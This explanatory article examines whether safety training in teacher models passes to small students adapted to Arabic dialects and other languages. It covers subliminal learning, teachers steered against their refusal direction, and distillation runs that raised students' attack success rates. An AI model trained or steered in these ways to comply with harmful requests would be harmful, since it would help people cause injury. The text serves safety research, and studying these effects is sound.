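# Does a teacher model's safety survive in a small model adapted to a new language, dialect or domain?

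## What does it mean to adapt a model without safety training?

A small language model has a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. An organisation can run a small model cheaply on its own hardware, without sending its data to anyone. But small models tend to handle English and a few other big languages well and the rest badly. Researchers therefore adapt an existing small model by training it further on text in the language, dialect or specialist field they need. Where such text is scarce, they have a larger model, called the teacher, write or translate it for the small model, called the student.

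Teacher models have usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, or at least to handle them with care, but students often get no such safety training. *NileChat* (El Mekki, Atou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such student, a 3-billion-parameter model for speakers of Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The paper says the model has had no "dedicated safety alignment", another name for safety training. It adds in mitigation that the training data came from curated sources "largely devoid of toxic content" and that the teacher was itself safety-aligned.

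They do not claim that this makes NileChat safe. Their ethics statement strongly recommends thorough testing and further safety evaluation before anyone deploys it, and they repeat the advice on their model card, *NileChat-3B (Moroccan & Egyptian Arabic Dialectal LLM)*. The same card lists conversation and content generation among the intended uses, and anyone willing to share contact details can download the weights. A developer in Cairo or Casablanca who does so gets a warning and two reassuring facts, but no measurement. (A family of models with nearly the same name, *Nile-Chat* (2025), covers Egyptian Arabic in Arabic and Latin script and is a different project.)

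### Where safety training normally sits

Chat models go through several stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a question about making a weapon, it might continue with an answer, more questions or a moral lecture, depending on the kind of document the question most resembles.

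Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains on pairs of a prompt and a desired answer, and starts to behave like an assistant. Many developers then add preference optimisation, in which the model trains on a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, or reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers and is rewarded for those that score well. The model card for IBM's small model *Granite-4.0-Micro* (2025) describes a typical recipe. IBM started from its own base model, applied SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merged models along the way.

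Safety training uses this same method, but with examples that pair harmful requests with refusals or careful answers. If developers leave those examples out, the model still learns to follow instructions, but the training doesn't show it which ones to refuse.

Developers can adapt a model to a new language at either of two training stages, and they used both for NileChat. Continued pre-training resumes next-word prediction on a large amount of plain text in the new language. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts and answers in that language.

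### How El Mekki and colleagues built NileChat

Little written text exists in either dialect, so the team made most of its dialect data itself. They chose Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere, as the teacher. It could write passable Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and its weights were open, so they could generate text in bulk without paying for each request.

For the pre-training data, Command R+ translated 5.5 million English texts from Fineweb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, into both dialects. The team also turned answers from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, into 1,200 descriptions of Egyptians and Moroccans. Command R+ then wrote stories, personal essays, blog posts, reviews and conversations as those people, drawing on local news, Wikipedia articles and proverbs. One sample is a blog post about koshari, the Egyptian dish of rice, pasta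 and lentils, in the voice of a 29-year-old part-time labourer from the Nile Delta. A third batch of data came from web searches that excluded social media and covered thousands of local topics such as food, clothes and festivals.

The team then mixed all this with existing text to make a corpus of 98.57 billion words, and continued pre-training Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model from Alibaba, on it for one pass. Much of the corpus is unrelated to dialect and was included to keep the model from losing what it had already learned.

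How much weight the two mitigating facts deserve depends on the proportions of the mixture. By El Mekki and colleagues' published word counts, text that Command R+ translated, wrote or transliterated makes up about 5% of it. Most of that is translation, and the pieces the model composed itself come to roughly 1%. The team names Wikipedia, educational and news text as its curated sources. English educational pages make up about half of the corpus, and Wikipedia and news add around 1%. But another 40% or so comes from FineWeb2, a general collection of web text, here mostly in Modern Standard Arabic and French. The team's list leaves out FineWeb2, which may be fairly clean because its makers filter it, but is still text from the open web. The filter that the NileChat team describes for its own generated text removed 3.97% of that text. It looked for repeated word sequences, a sign of broken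 output, and did not check for harmful content.

The last stage was fine-tuning on about 2.6 million prompts with answers, which the team describes as predominantly translated. Command R+ translated two English instruction collections, SmolTalk and TÜLU. The team added an existing Moroccan set, tasks converted from two Arabic benchmarks, and some 130,000 questions and answers that Command R+ wrote from the pages about local culture. None of the listed datasets is a safety set, though the general-purpose ones may contain a few refusals. The team trained one version for each dialect and averaged the weights of the two to get the final model.

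NileChat did pick up some of an assistant's tone. In one sample output, it answers a question about how it would behave on first meeting a Moroccan, and the answer begins with a statement that, as an AI assistant, it is programmed to be respectful and polite. A model can pick up that tone and still answer a request for a bomb recipe, so the sample isn't evidence either way about whether NileChat refuses harmful requests.

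The evaluation was broad. It covered:

- general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension in both dialects (MMLU, HellaSwag and Belebele)
- knowledge of Egyptian and Moroccan culture (Palm)
- translation between the dialects, Modern Standard Arabic, English and French
- agreement with local values, using questions from the World Values Survey.

NileChat did better on Belebele than Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen-2.5-3B. It answered 72.67% of the Egyptian questions correctly, against 51.33%, and 70.33% of the Moroccan ones, against 41.44%.

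None of these tests is a safety benchmark. The last might be mistaken for one because the paper calls it "value alignment", but its score is the share of survey respondents who picked the same option as the model, averaged over the questions. A model can closely match Egyptian opinion on migration or corruption and still explain how to forge a passport.

### Kakugo: the same approach for 54 languages

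NileChat took hundreds of hours on high-end hardware. Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) present a much cheaper pipeline in *Kakugo*. Given only the name of a language, it produces training data and a small model for that language for less than $50. They ran it for 54 languages, including Egyptian Arabic.

The teacher here is GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which does more than Command R+ did. It generates topics from seeds such as "daily life", "health" and "practical skills", along with situations in which a speaker of the language might use a chatbot, and writes prompts for both. It also writes prompts about web texts in the language. It then answers all of these prompts, with its reasoning recorded, and translates part of an English instruction collection. The full set for a language has 34,000 to 50,000 examples. Devine and colleagues use it to fine-tune Granite 4 Micro,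 the IBM model mentioned above, in a single pass, without continued pre-training.

They tested the adapted models on five tasks: topic classification, two kinds of question answering, and translation into and out of English. Native speakers of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba also compared the adapted models' answers with the original Granite's, but again there was no safety test.

The team discusses harm only in relation to the dataset. They worried that the synthetic text might contain offensive content or personal information, so they chose a teacher with a strong ability to refuse to produce such material and did not ask it for any. They acknowledge that some may still have slipped through. This is a reasonable way to keep bad text out of a dataset, but it does not ensure that the student will refuse anything, and the pipeline gives the student few chances to learn to do so.

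The teacher's standing instructions show why. When GPT-OSS answers a prompt, it is told to follow any instructions it is given "correctly and fully". The only requests it is told to decline are those for web addresses, which it might make up. In the translation step, the pipeline discards any output that doesn't fit a fixed format. If GPT-OSS refused to translate a nasty conversation, the pipeline would most likely discard the refusal, leaving both the conversation and the refusal out of the student's training data.

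Something similar has happened with translation. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, notes that the machine translation system used for an earlier Arabic test set refused to translate some of the harmful English prompts. As a result, the Arabic set was milder than the English original.

### What passes from teacher to student

Training a student on a teacher's output is called distillation, and there are several kinds. NileChat and Kakugo both use response distillation, in which the only teacher output the student trains on is text. In logit distillation, the student also learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token.

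Distillation methods also differ in which model writes the training text. In off-policy distillation, the student learns to imitate text written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them token by token. This requires access to those probabilities throughout training, whereas response distillation needs only the teacher's finished text. Kakugo's price depends on needing only finished text, as does the option of using a teacher that is available only through a paid interface.

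Translation is hard to classify because the source text determines the content and the teacher supplies only the wording. If a safety-trained teacher translates a lesson on photosynthesis into Egyptian Arabic, a small model trained on the translation learns some of the dialect but very little of the teacher's safety behaviour.

### What a safety test would measure

Counting only refusals misses other good answers to harmful requests. Abdelnasser and colleagues sort answers into four types. In a refusal, the model explicitly declines and gives nothing usable. In a safe answer, the model engages with the request without helping to cause harm, for instance by discouraging the person or suggesting a better option. A controversial answer could be harmful or harmless depending on who asks and why. An unsafe answer contains details that somebody could act on.

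The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer:

ASR = unsafe answers ÷ harmful prompts × 100%

HarmBench, a widely used English test, has 400 harmful behaviours. A model that gave unsafe answers to 60 of them would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 15%, and a lower ASR is safer. Some developers subtract the ASR from 100 instead. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports the result as a "refusal rate", which counts every harmful request that the model does not meaningfully fulfil.

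That definition can make a small model look safe because it is incompetent in a language. A model that barely speaks Moroccan Arabic will answer a harmful Moroccan prompt incoherently, and the answer counts as a refusal because it doesn't fulfil the request. Adaptation that makes the model fluent could then raise its ASR even if its readiness to help with harm had not changed. The four types of Abdelnasser and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they require a refusal to be explicit.

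A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything, so testers measure over-refusal too, and users learn little from either number alone. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. *Jais 3* measures it with XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.

Tests of this kind for NileChat's two dialects were hard to find when El Mekki and colleagues released the model in 2025, but they are easier to find now. SalamahBench has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, including Egyptian and Moroccan, and researchers can request it from its team.

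### Three places safety could come from

Abdelnasser and colleagues write that safety in most Arabic models is "often inherited indirectly" from multilingual or English-centred training data. A model could inherit safety this way by any of three routes, which fail for different reasons.

One possible source of safe behavior is the teacher. If its text contains refusals or shows care around dangerous subjects, the student may copy them. Answers that Command R+ composed itself make up about 5% of NileChat's fine-tuning data, and they cover topics like recipes and local customs, which gave it little occasion to refuse. GPT-OSS wrote a much larger part of Kakugo's data. A seed like "health" could occasionally lead to a delicate question, but no step in the pipeline is designed to produce one.

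Clean pre-training data might also make an adapted model safe, in the hope that a model that has never read harmful material cannot reproduce it. For NileChat, the main weakness in this argument is that Alibaba had already trained the base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on its own corpus. The share of FineWeb2 text matters less. El Mekki and colleagues curated the text they added, but they had no control over Alibaba's corpus and took steps to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from it.

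The two projects differ in their starting model, the checkpoint from which adaptation begins. Qwen-2.5-3B is a base model with no safety training to pass on. Kakugo's students start from Granite 4 Micro, which already has some safety that adaptation could weaken. Devine and colleagues call it their "base model" throughout, meaning the baseline they compare against, but the checkpoint named in their training settings is IBM's finished chat model. IBM says it kept safety in mind when aligning the model, and reports scores of 97.06 on SALAD-Bench and 86.05 on AttaQ, two safety benchmarks.

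How much of it they could use is less clear. IBM fine-tuned the model mostly on English and lists twelve supported languages. Of Kakugo's 54 languages, only Egyptian and Najdi Arabic are among the twelve, and only if they count as Arabic. IBM also asks users to do safety testing and tuning for their own tasks. Part of a chat model's good behaviour may also come from its system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the conversation, rather than from its weights. IBM added a default system prompt to a sister model, *Granite-4.0-H-Micro* (2025), a few days after release to steer it towards safer responses. A developer who writes a new system prompt for a new language may replace the default without noticing.

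Devine and colleagues compared the original Granite with their adapted versions on all five language tasks. They did not run SALAD-Bench or AttaQ on any of these models, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning changed those scores.

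## What can a student learn about refusing from its teacher's text?

El Mekki and colleagues mention the teacher's safety training as an advantage of NileChat. That training can help only if the teacher's text changes how the student answers harmful requests, which depends on what the text contains and what the training objective measures.

### What the two losses measure

In response distillation, the student goes through the teacher's answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss, the number that training brings down, depends only on the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote. This is the cross-entropy loss:

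L_text = −(1/N) · Σ log S(t | x, c)

x is the prompt, t is a token of the teacher's answer, c is the part of the answer before t, and S is the student's probability for t. The sum runs over all N answer tokens in the training set. A token with a student probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. In continued pre-training there is no prompt, and the sum includes every token of the document.

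Logit distillation replaces the single written token with T, the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A common choice of loss is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, write out for language models:

L_logit = (1/N) · Σ Σᵥ T(v | x, c) · [log T(v | x, c) − log S(v | x, c)]

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The loss is zero only if the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly at every position. Suppose that, on a borderline question, the teacher gives a probability of 0.7 to an opening that leads into an answer and 0.3 to one that leads into a refusal. Training on one written reply shows the student only the opening that was sampled, while training with the KL loss gives it both probabilities.

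Otherwise the two losses are closely related. Tang and colleagues point out that if a developer keeps only the teacher's most likely token, the KL loss becomes cross-entropy on that token, weighted by the teacher's probability, plus a term that doesn't depend on the student.

Both losses are averages over the prompts in the training set, so a request for a bomb recipe that isn't in the set doesn't affect either one. Two students could therefore reach exactly the same loss on 40,000 questions about cooking and football, even if one would refuse the bomb request and the other would answer it. The teacher's full probabilities give the student much more information about each position in the training text, but none directly about prompts that are missing from it.

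The student's answers to harmful requests can still change. The same weights process every prompt, so an update that improves answers about football also slightly changes the answer about bombs. The loss doesn't specify the direction of that change, which depends on the starting model and on how the training generalises. A chat model that already refuses may continue to do so, although *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken refusal. A base model has no tendency to refuse in the first place. Fine-tuning it on thousands of helpful answers teaches it to answer requests, and the simplest generalisation is to answer harmful ones too.

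*DART* (2026), a study of models that have to decide when demographic differences matter, describes a student that acquired its teacher's reasoning but not the constraints that kept the teacher's outputs safe. The study suggests, only as a hypothesis, that distillation may pass on explicit task knowledge but lose implicit restraint.

### Where a refusal could enter the text

When Command R+ translates a text, the source determines the content, so the model would add a refusal only if it declined to translate, and educational pages rarely give it reason to. The student can still learn some caution, because the educational material covers health and medicine, and advice to see a doctor stays in the text when it is translated into Egyptian Arabic. But that caution comes from the original writer, and any competent translator would have passed it on.

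The same goes for translated instruction data, where a refusal in the English original becomes a refusal in the dialect. So most of what NileChat could have learned about refusing from its fine-tuning depends on two English collections, SmolTalk and TÜLU-V2-mix. El Mekki and colleagues had SmolTalk translated into Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, French and Modern Standard Arabic, and TÜLU-V2-mix into Egyptian Arabic. Their description of the data doesn't include how many refusals the collections contain. A developer could get a rough count by searching the English originals for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", then search the translations to see how many refusals remain.

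Persona-based writing gives the teacher more freedom. Command R+ wrote about 300,000 Egyptian pieces and 150,000 Moroccan ones in each of five genres, from stories to reviews. If its safety training kept dangerous detail out of a story, nothing in the text marks what it might have left out. The text also contains no examples of an assistant declining a user's request, which is the pattern a student would need to copy. A character in a story may turn down a bribe, but that is very different from a chatbot refusing a request for malware.

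Kakugo's data consists mainly of answers to everyday prompts. These answers can include refusals if some of the prompts call for them.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a training set has 40,000 prompt-answer pairs, about the size of one of Kakugo's, that 0.1% of the prompts are harmful requests, and that the teacher refuses every one. The student then sees 40 refusals. If a refusal runs to 30 tokens and an ordinary answer to 300, the refusals supply 1,200 of some 12 million answer tokens, or 0.01% of the terms in the average. Their influence is larger than this at first, because a student that never refuses gives refusals a low probability and so has a high loss on them. It is still small. (At the same invented rate, NileChat's 2.6 million prompts would yield 2,600 refusals.)

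Forty examples can teach a student the usual wording and level of politeness of a refusal in a language, and perhaps the habit of offering an alternative. If the starting model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones in English, a few dozen examples might be enough for it to do the same in the new language, but this would need to be tested.

If a model can't already refuse harmful requests, 40 pairs of requests and refusals can't show it which ones to refuse. Spread over ten kinds of harm, they come to four each, so there might be one about forging a passport and none about poisoning a neighbour's dog. Without similar but harmless requests beside them, the student may also learn to refuse whenever a word like "kill" comes up. And if the teacher complies with five of the 40 harmful requests, the student learns from five examples of complying. The same 40 pairs could help Granite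 a fair amount and a Qwen base model very little, so the number of refusals in the teacher's text doesn't measure how safe the student will be.

A teacher's token probabilities contain more information than its text. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer a particular animal, then used their probabilities to train students on text screened for animal words. The teacher's ten most likely next tokens included words related to its animal more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model's did. When the team removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, much less of the preference passed to the students. By analogy, a cautious teacher's probabilities on a medical question might reveal a likely warning that its text left out, but its probabilities on a koshari recipe would reveal almost nothing about refusing.

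Knowledge distillation, which trains a student to match its teacher's probabilities, also copies less of the teacher than its name suggests. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 small image, audio and language models. As a control, they replaced the teacher with a uniform distribution, which contains no information. This control frequently gave the largest gains in accuracy. When students did resemble their teacher, they tended to pick up more of its mistakes than of its correct answers. The language models were tiny and trained on Shakespeare, so the result may not carry over to chat models. In any case, neither NileChat nor Kakugo used the teacher's probabilities.

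### Can a trait pass through unrelated text?

The loss doesn't determine how the student behaves on prompts missing from its training text. But there is good evidence that generalisation sometimes brings the student's behaviour on those prompts closer to the teacher's.

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's favourite.

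Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the two models to start from the same weights. In a simplified version, let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that step with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from other weights, the difference in outputs no longer comes from Δ alone, and the guarantee no longer holds.

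*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches the same condition with a different argument. It treats the teacher as effectively a random network, which turns a preference for owls into an arbitrary shift in the numbers it generates. Only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from that shift.

#### The dispute over LoRA

Much of this research uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions it can use to change each weight matrix. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, fine-tunes students at rank 8 on 10,000 samples.

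In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that LoRA produces subliminal learning. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

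Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the first part of this is wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the trait best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model.

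The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, though it depends heavily on the settings. El Mekki and colleagues trained all of NileChat's weights on far more data than any of these experiments used, so their training method doesn't rule out the effect.

#### From favourite animals to refusals

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether students pick up a teacher's refusal behavior, rather than a harmless preference such as a love of cats. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses. The team steered two teachers' activations against that direction with increasing strength, so that they refused less and less. Each teacher then answered harmless prompts drawn from a pool of 1,000. The team trained fresh copies of the same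 model on these answers, then tested both teachers and students on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of the harmful prompts and its student to 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. Llama-2-7B was more resistant. A teacher with an attack success rate of 45% produced a student with a rate of 5%, and the student's rate rose to 25% only when the teacher's reached 94%.

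This is a large effect for at most a thousand harmless prompts, but it shows students that could already refuse becoming worse at it. The experiment doesn't include a student like NileChat, which starts from a base model and would have to learn to refuse. Konig and colleagues also leave open whether pushing the teacher in a random direction would have done similar damage.

Even when the teacher and student are identical models, the student may not pick up exactly the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how data from a teacher with one trait changed a student's preference for each of 30 related answers. Data from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald raised the student's log-probability for "green" more than for "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. The traits were colours,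 cities and animals, so the results are a weak basis for predicting what a teacher's caution would become in a student. It might, for instance, become a general primness that shows up as over-refusal. A safety test that checks only for the teacher's exact behaviour could miss a related change like this.

### When teacher and student come from different families

NileChat's teacher came from Cohere and its starting model from Alibaba. Kakugo's teacher came from OpenAI and its starting model from IBM. If subliminal learning strictly required shared starting weights, it would be irrelevant to both projects.

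A student can pick up a teacher's preference from number sequences even when the two models have different starting weights. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on sequences from teachers that differed from them in starting weights, pre-training data, size or architecture. They found some transfer in every condition, though it was usually much weaker than when the models matched. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's preferred animal exceeded that of every control student. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. It happened in 14% of runs between the Pythia and OLMo families, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

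Feng and colleagues saw a similar gap with larger chat models. They trained a Llama student and a Qwen student, with the same settings, on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for the Qwen student.

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, partly because it's hard to remove all trace of a trait from prose. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher that favored, for example, Catholicism answer everyday instructions, and removed every answer in which a judge model detected the preference. Students from other families still acquired the preference. Feng and colleagues searched the filtered data and found words like "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. A second judge model rejected about half of a sample of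 those answers, compared with 2% of the rest. Much of what passed between families may have been meaning that the first filter missed.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary distillation. Tang and Yen made two altered versions of the teacher, Qwen3-32B, by training it on 22 short scenarios. One version became more accepting of harm to people for an operational goal, and the other less accepting. Both versions and the unaltered model then answered questions from a pool of 16,364 on science and technical subjects. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, which left no harmful requests or refusals in the data. They then fine-tuned three smaller chat models on the answers.

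The table gives results, in percent, from two benchmarks. ManagerBench puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk of injury. The harm-avoidance score is the share of cases in which the model avoids the risk. HarmBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After unaltered teacher | After harm-accepting teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher |
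|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm avoidance | 35 | 46 | 31 | 59 |
| | HarmBench ASR | 12.5 | 21 | 20.5 | 22 |
| Ministral-8B | Harm avoidance | 14 | 25 | 19 | 34 |
| | HarmBench ASR | 39 | 32 | 39 | 29.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm avoidance | 24 | 45 | 28 | 52 |
| | HarmBench ASR | 10.5 | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |

In all three students, harm avoidance shifts toward the teacher's level, even though two of the students come from other companies. So a teacher can pass a disposition to a student from another model family through correct answers to science questions. With a second teacher, from Mistral, the effect was weaker, and it almost disappeared in the Granite student.

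The three versions of the Qwen teacher all had an attack success rate of about 5%, so comparing their students with one another can't show whether a difference in refusing would have passed on. Comparing the students with the teacher is more informative, and it shows that the starting model was a better guide to the outcome than the teacher was. After training on text from a teacher that almost always refused harmful requests, Ministral-8B still complied with roughly a third of them. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 12.5% to over 20%, further from the teacher's. Only Granite ended up near 5%, and it had begun at 10.5%.

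Tang and Yen also tried to find what in the text transmits the disposition. At about 2% of positions in an answer, the two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". Leaving those positions out of the loss shrank the difference in harm avoidance between the two students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. Even a developer with both teachers to compare would therefore leave much of the difference in place using this method.

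In another test, which bears on translation, they had each small model paraphrase the teachers' answers before any student trained on them. The difference between the teachers survived, but the paraphrasing model also had an effect. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance fell 14.5 points from its starting level when it trained on Ministral's paraphrases of the unaltered teacher's answers, and rose 18.6 points when it trained on Granite's, though the content was meant to be the same.

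A model that supplies only the wording can therefore change how a student weighs risks to people. Command R+ supplied the wording for most of NileChat's fine-tuning data, so it may well have affected NileChat. But the experiment gives no reason to assume that Command R+'s safety training made the effect a good one. The unaltered Mistral teacher, an instruction-tuned model, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance from 35% to 27%. To find out what Command R+ did to NileChat, someone would have to train a second student on the same material translated by another model, then test both students with the same harmful prompts.

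## How safe are students of safe teachers when they are tested?

Several teams have trained students on a teacher's answers to ordinary questions and then tested them with harmful prompts. The student's attack success rate (ASR) rose by a percentage point or two in the mildest case and more than tripled in the worst. One student refused more often than before, but only in Chinese. The teacher's safety explains only part of this variation. The student's starting model, the format of the training data and the choice of test seem to matter at least as much.

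### Students that could already refuse

The mildest result comes from the control condition of Konig and colleagues' experiment with weakened teachers. The chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each learned from an unaltered copy of themselves. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 2% for Llama-2 and from 4% to 6% for Qwen. On 100 test prompts, these increases amount to one extra unsafe answer for Llama-2 and two for Qwen, and could easily be due to chance.

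So training on harmless answers doesn't have to damage refusal. But each student here was a copy of its teacher, so it already gave a high probability to most of the tokens it trained on, and its weights probably changed little. Distillation usually has to change a student more than this, especially when the student learns from a different model or in a language it barely writes.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues used chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to teach chat models with 2 to 3 billion from the same family (Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5). They trained the students with rank-8 LoRA adapters on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. Half of the loss was cross-entropy on Dolly's answers, and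 the other half was the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities.

They trained each student in two formats. One format wrapped every example in the model's chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The other gave the same text without the markers, under plain headings for the instruction and the response. In the main tests, all students got the chat template, as they would in normal use. A Llama 2 classifier judged the answers to HarmBench, and a fine-tuned Mistral model judged those to SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests.

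The table gives the ASR in percent. The last column is for students that trained on Dolly's answers alone, without a teacher.

| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.18 | 29.81 | 39.75 | 22.50 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 27.36 | 30.86 | 28.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.56 | 14.25 | 19.56 | 13.25 |
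| | SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 19.18 | 51.36 | 53.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.69 | 17.81 | 30.81 | 31.94 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 34.93 | 40.99 | 41.67 |

With the chat template, every student became less safe on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but the two largest increases in attack success rate (ASR) came on different tests. Llama's ASR more than tripled on HarmBench but rose by only four points on SORRY-Bench, while Gemma's more than tripled on SORRY-Bench and rose by eight points on HarmBench. On AdvBench and JailbreakBench, no distilled student's ASR exceeded 11%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could badly misjudge how much safety a student had lost.

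With plain text, most of the scores barely moved. The exception, Llama's 29.81% on HarmBench, looks like an outlier. When Budathoki and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with its reverse, or with a mixture of the two, the Llama student trained on plain text scored about 12.5%, roughly where it had started. The original run had also left the model's refusal direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the starting model's (1 means identical). The damage from the chat template persisted under the same two changes to the loss, with Llama's ASR still about 26.5%.

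However, plain text improved Llama's answers to ordinary instructions less than the chat template did. The score for how closely they matched reference answers rose from 19.84 to 24.75 with plain text and to 29.03 with the chat template, so some of the safety that plain text preserved may simply reflect weaker training. Budathoki and colleagues think weaker training can't be the whole explanation, partly because the chat-distilled models' refusal directions had moved so much. Gemma's had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to the original.

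The teacher may have had little to do with the loss of safety (see the last column of the table). Fine-tuning on Dolly without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Qwen on both tests. Only Llama on HarmBench was much less safe with a teacher than without one.

It's also doubtful whether the teachers were still safe. Budathoki and colleagues describe them as ordinary chat models but label them as fine-tuned in one table. In that table, the Llama teacher scores 30.44 for ordinary instructions. The original chat model scored 20.20, and a version that the team fine-tuned on Dolly with the chat template scored 30.33, so the teacher was very probably a fine-tuned model. The same fine-tuning raised the larger Gemma model's ASR on SORRY-Bench from 12.05% to 46.36%. If this fine-tuned Gemma taught Gemma-2-2B, the student's ASR of 51.36% isn't far from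 its teacher's, and the experiment provides little evidence about what a safe teacher would have done.

### Is the student's chat template to blame?

Budathoki and colleagues argue that the template on the student's side is the main cause of the damage. They tested this by training students with the chat template while taking the teacher's probabilities from plain text, and the other way round.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench ASR (%) | Gemma, SORRY-Bench ASR (%) |
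|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 12.18 | 16.04 |
| Plain text | Plain text | 29.81 | 19.18 |
| Plain text | Chat template | 11.44 | 16.90 |
| Chat template | Plain text | 13.44 | 18.33 |
| Chat template | Chat template | 39.75 | 51.36 |

The student's chat template does not seem to be the main cause of the safety loss. When only the student used the template, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by just 1.26 points for Llama and 2.29 for Gemma. The largest losses came when both teacher and student used it.

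Averages over the combinations don't support the argument much either. For Gemma, switching the student to the chat template adds 16.8 points on average, and switching the teacher adds 15.4. Elsewhere, Budathoki and colleagues call the matched chat setting the main source of the damage, which fits their numbers better.

Training Gemma on Dolly in the chat format, with no teacher, took it to 53.18% on SORRY-Bench. Oddly, adding a teacher that read plain text, as in the crossed runs, brought this down to 18.33%. Perhaps the teacher's probabilities held the student close to its original behaviour, or perhaps the mismatched formats gave it a confusing signal and it learned little. The team doesn't give the crossed students' scores on ordinary tasks, so it's hard to tell.

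The crossing has no counterpart in response distillation, because the student trains on finished text without the teacher's probabilities. Fine-tuning a chat model on such text, as Devine and colleagues did for Kakugo, is closest to the "no teacher" column of the first table. The teacher then influences the student only through its answers.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

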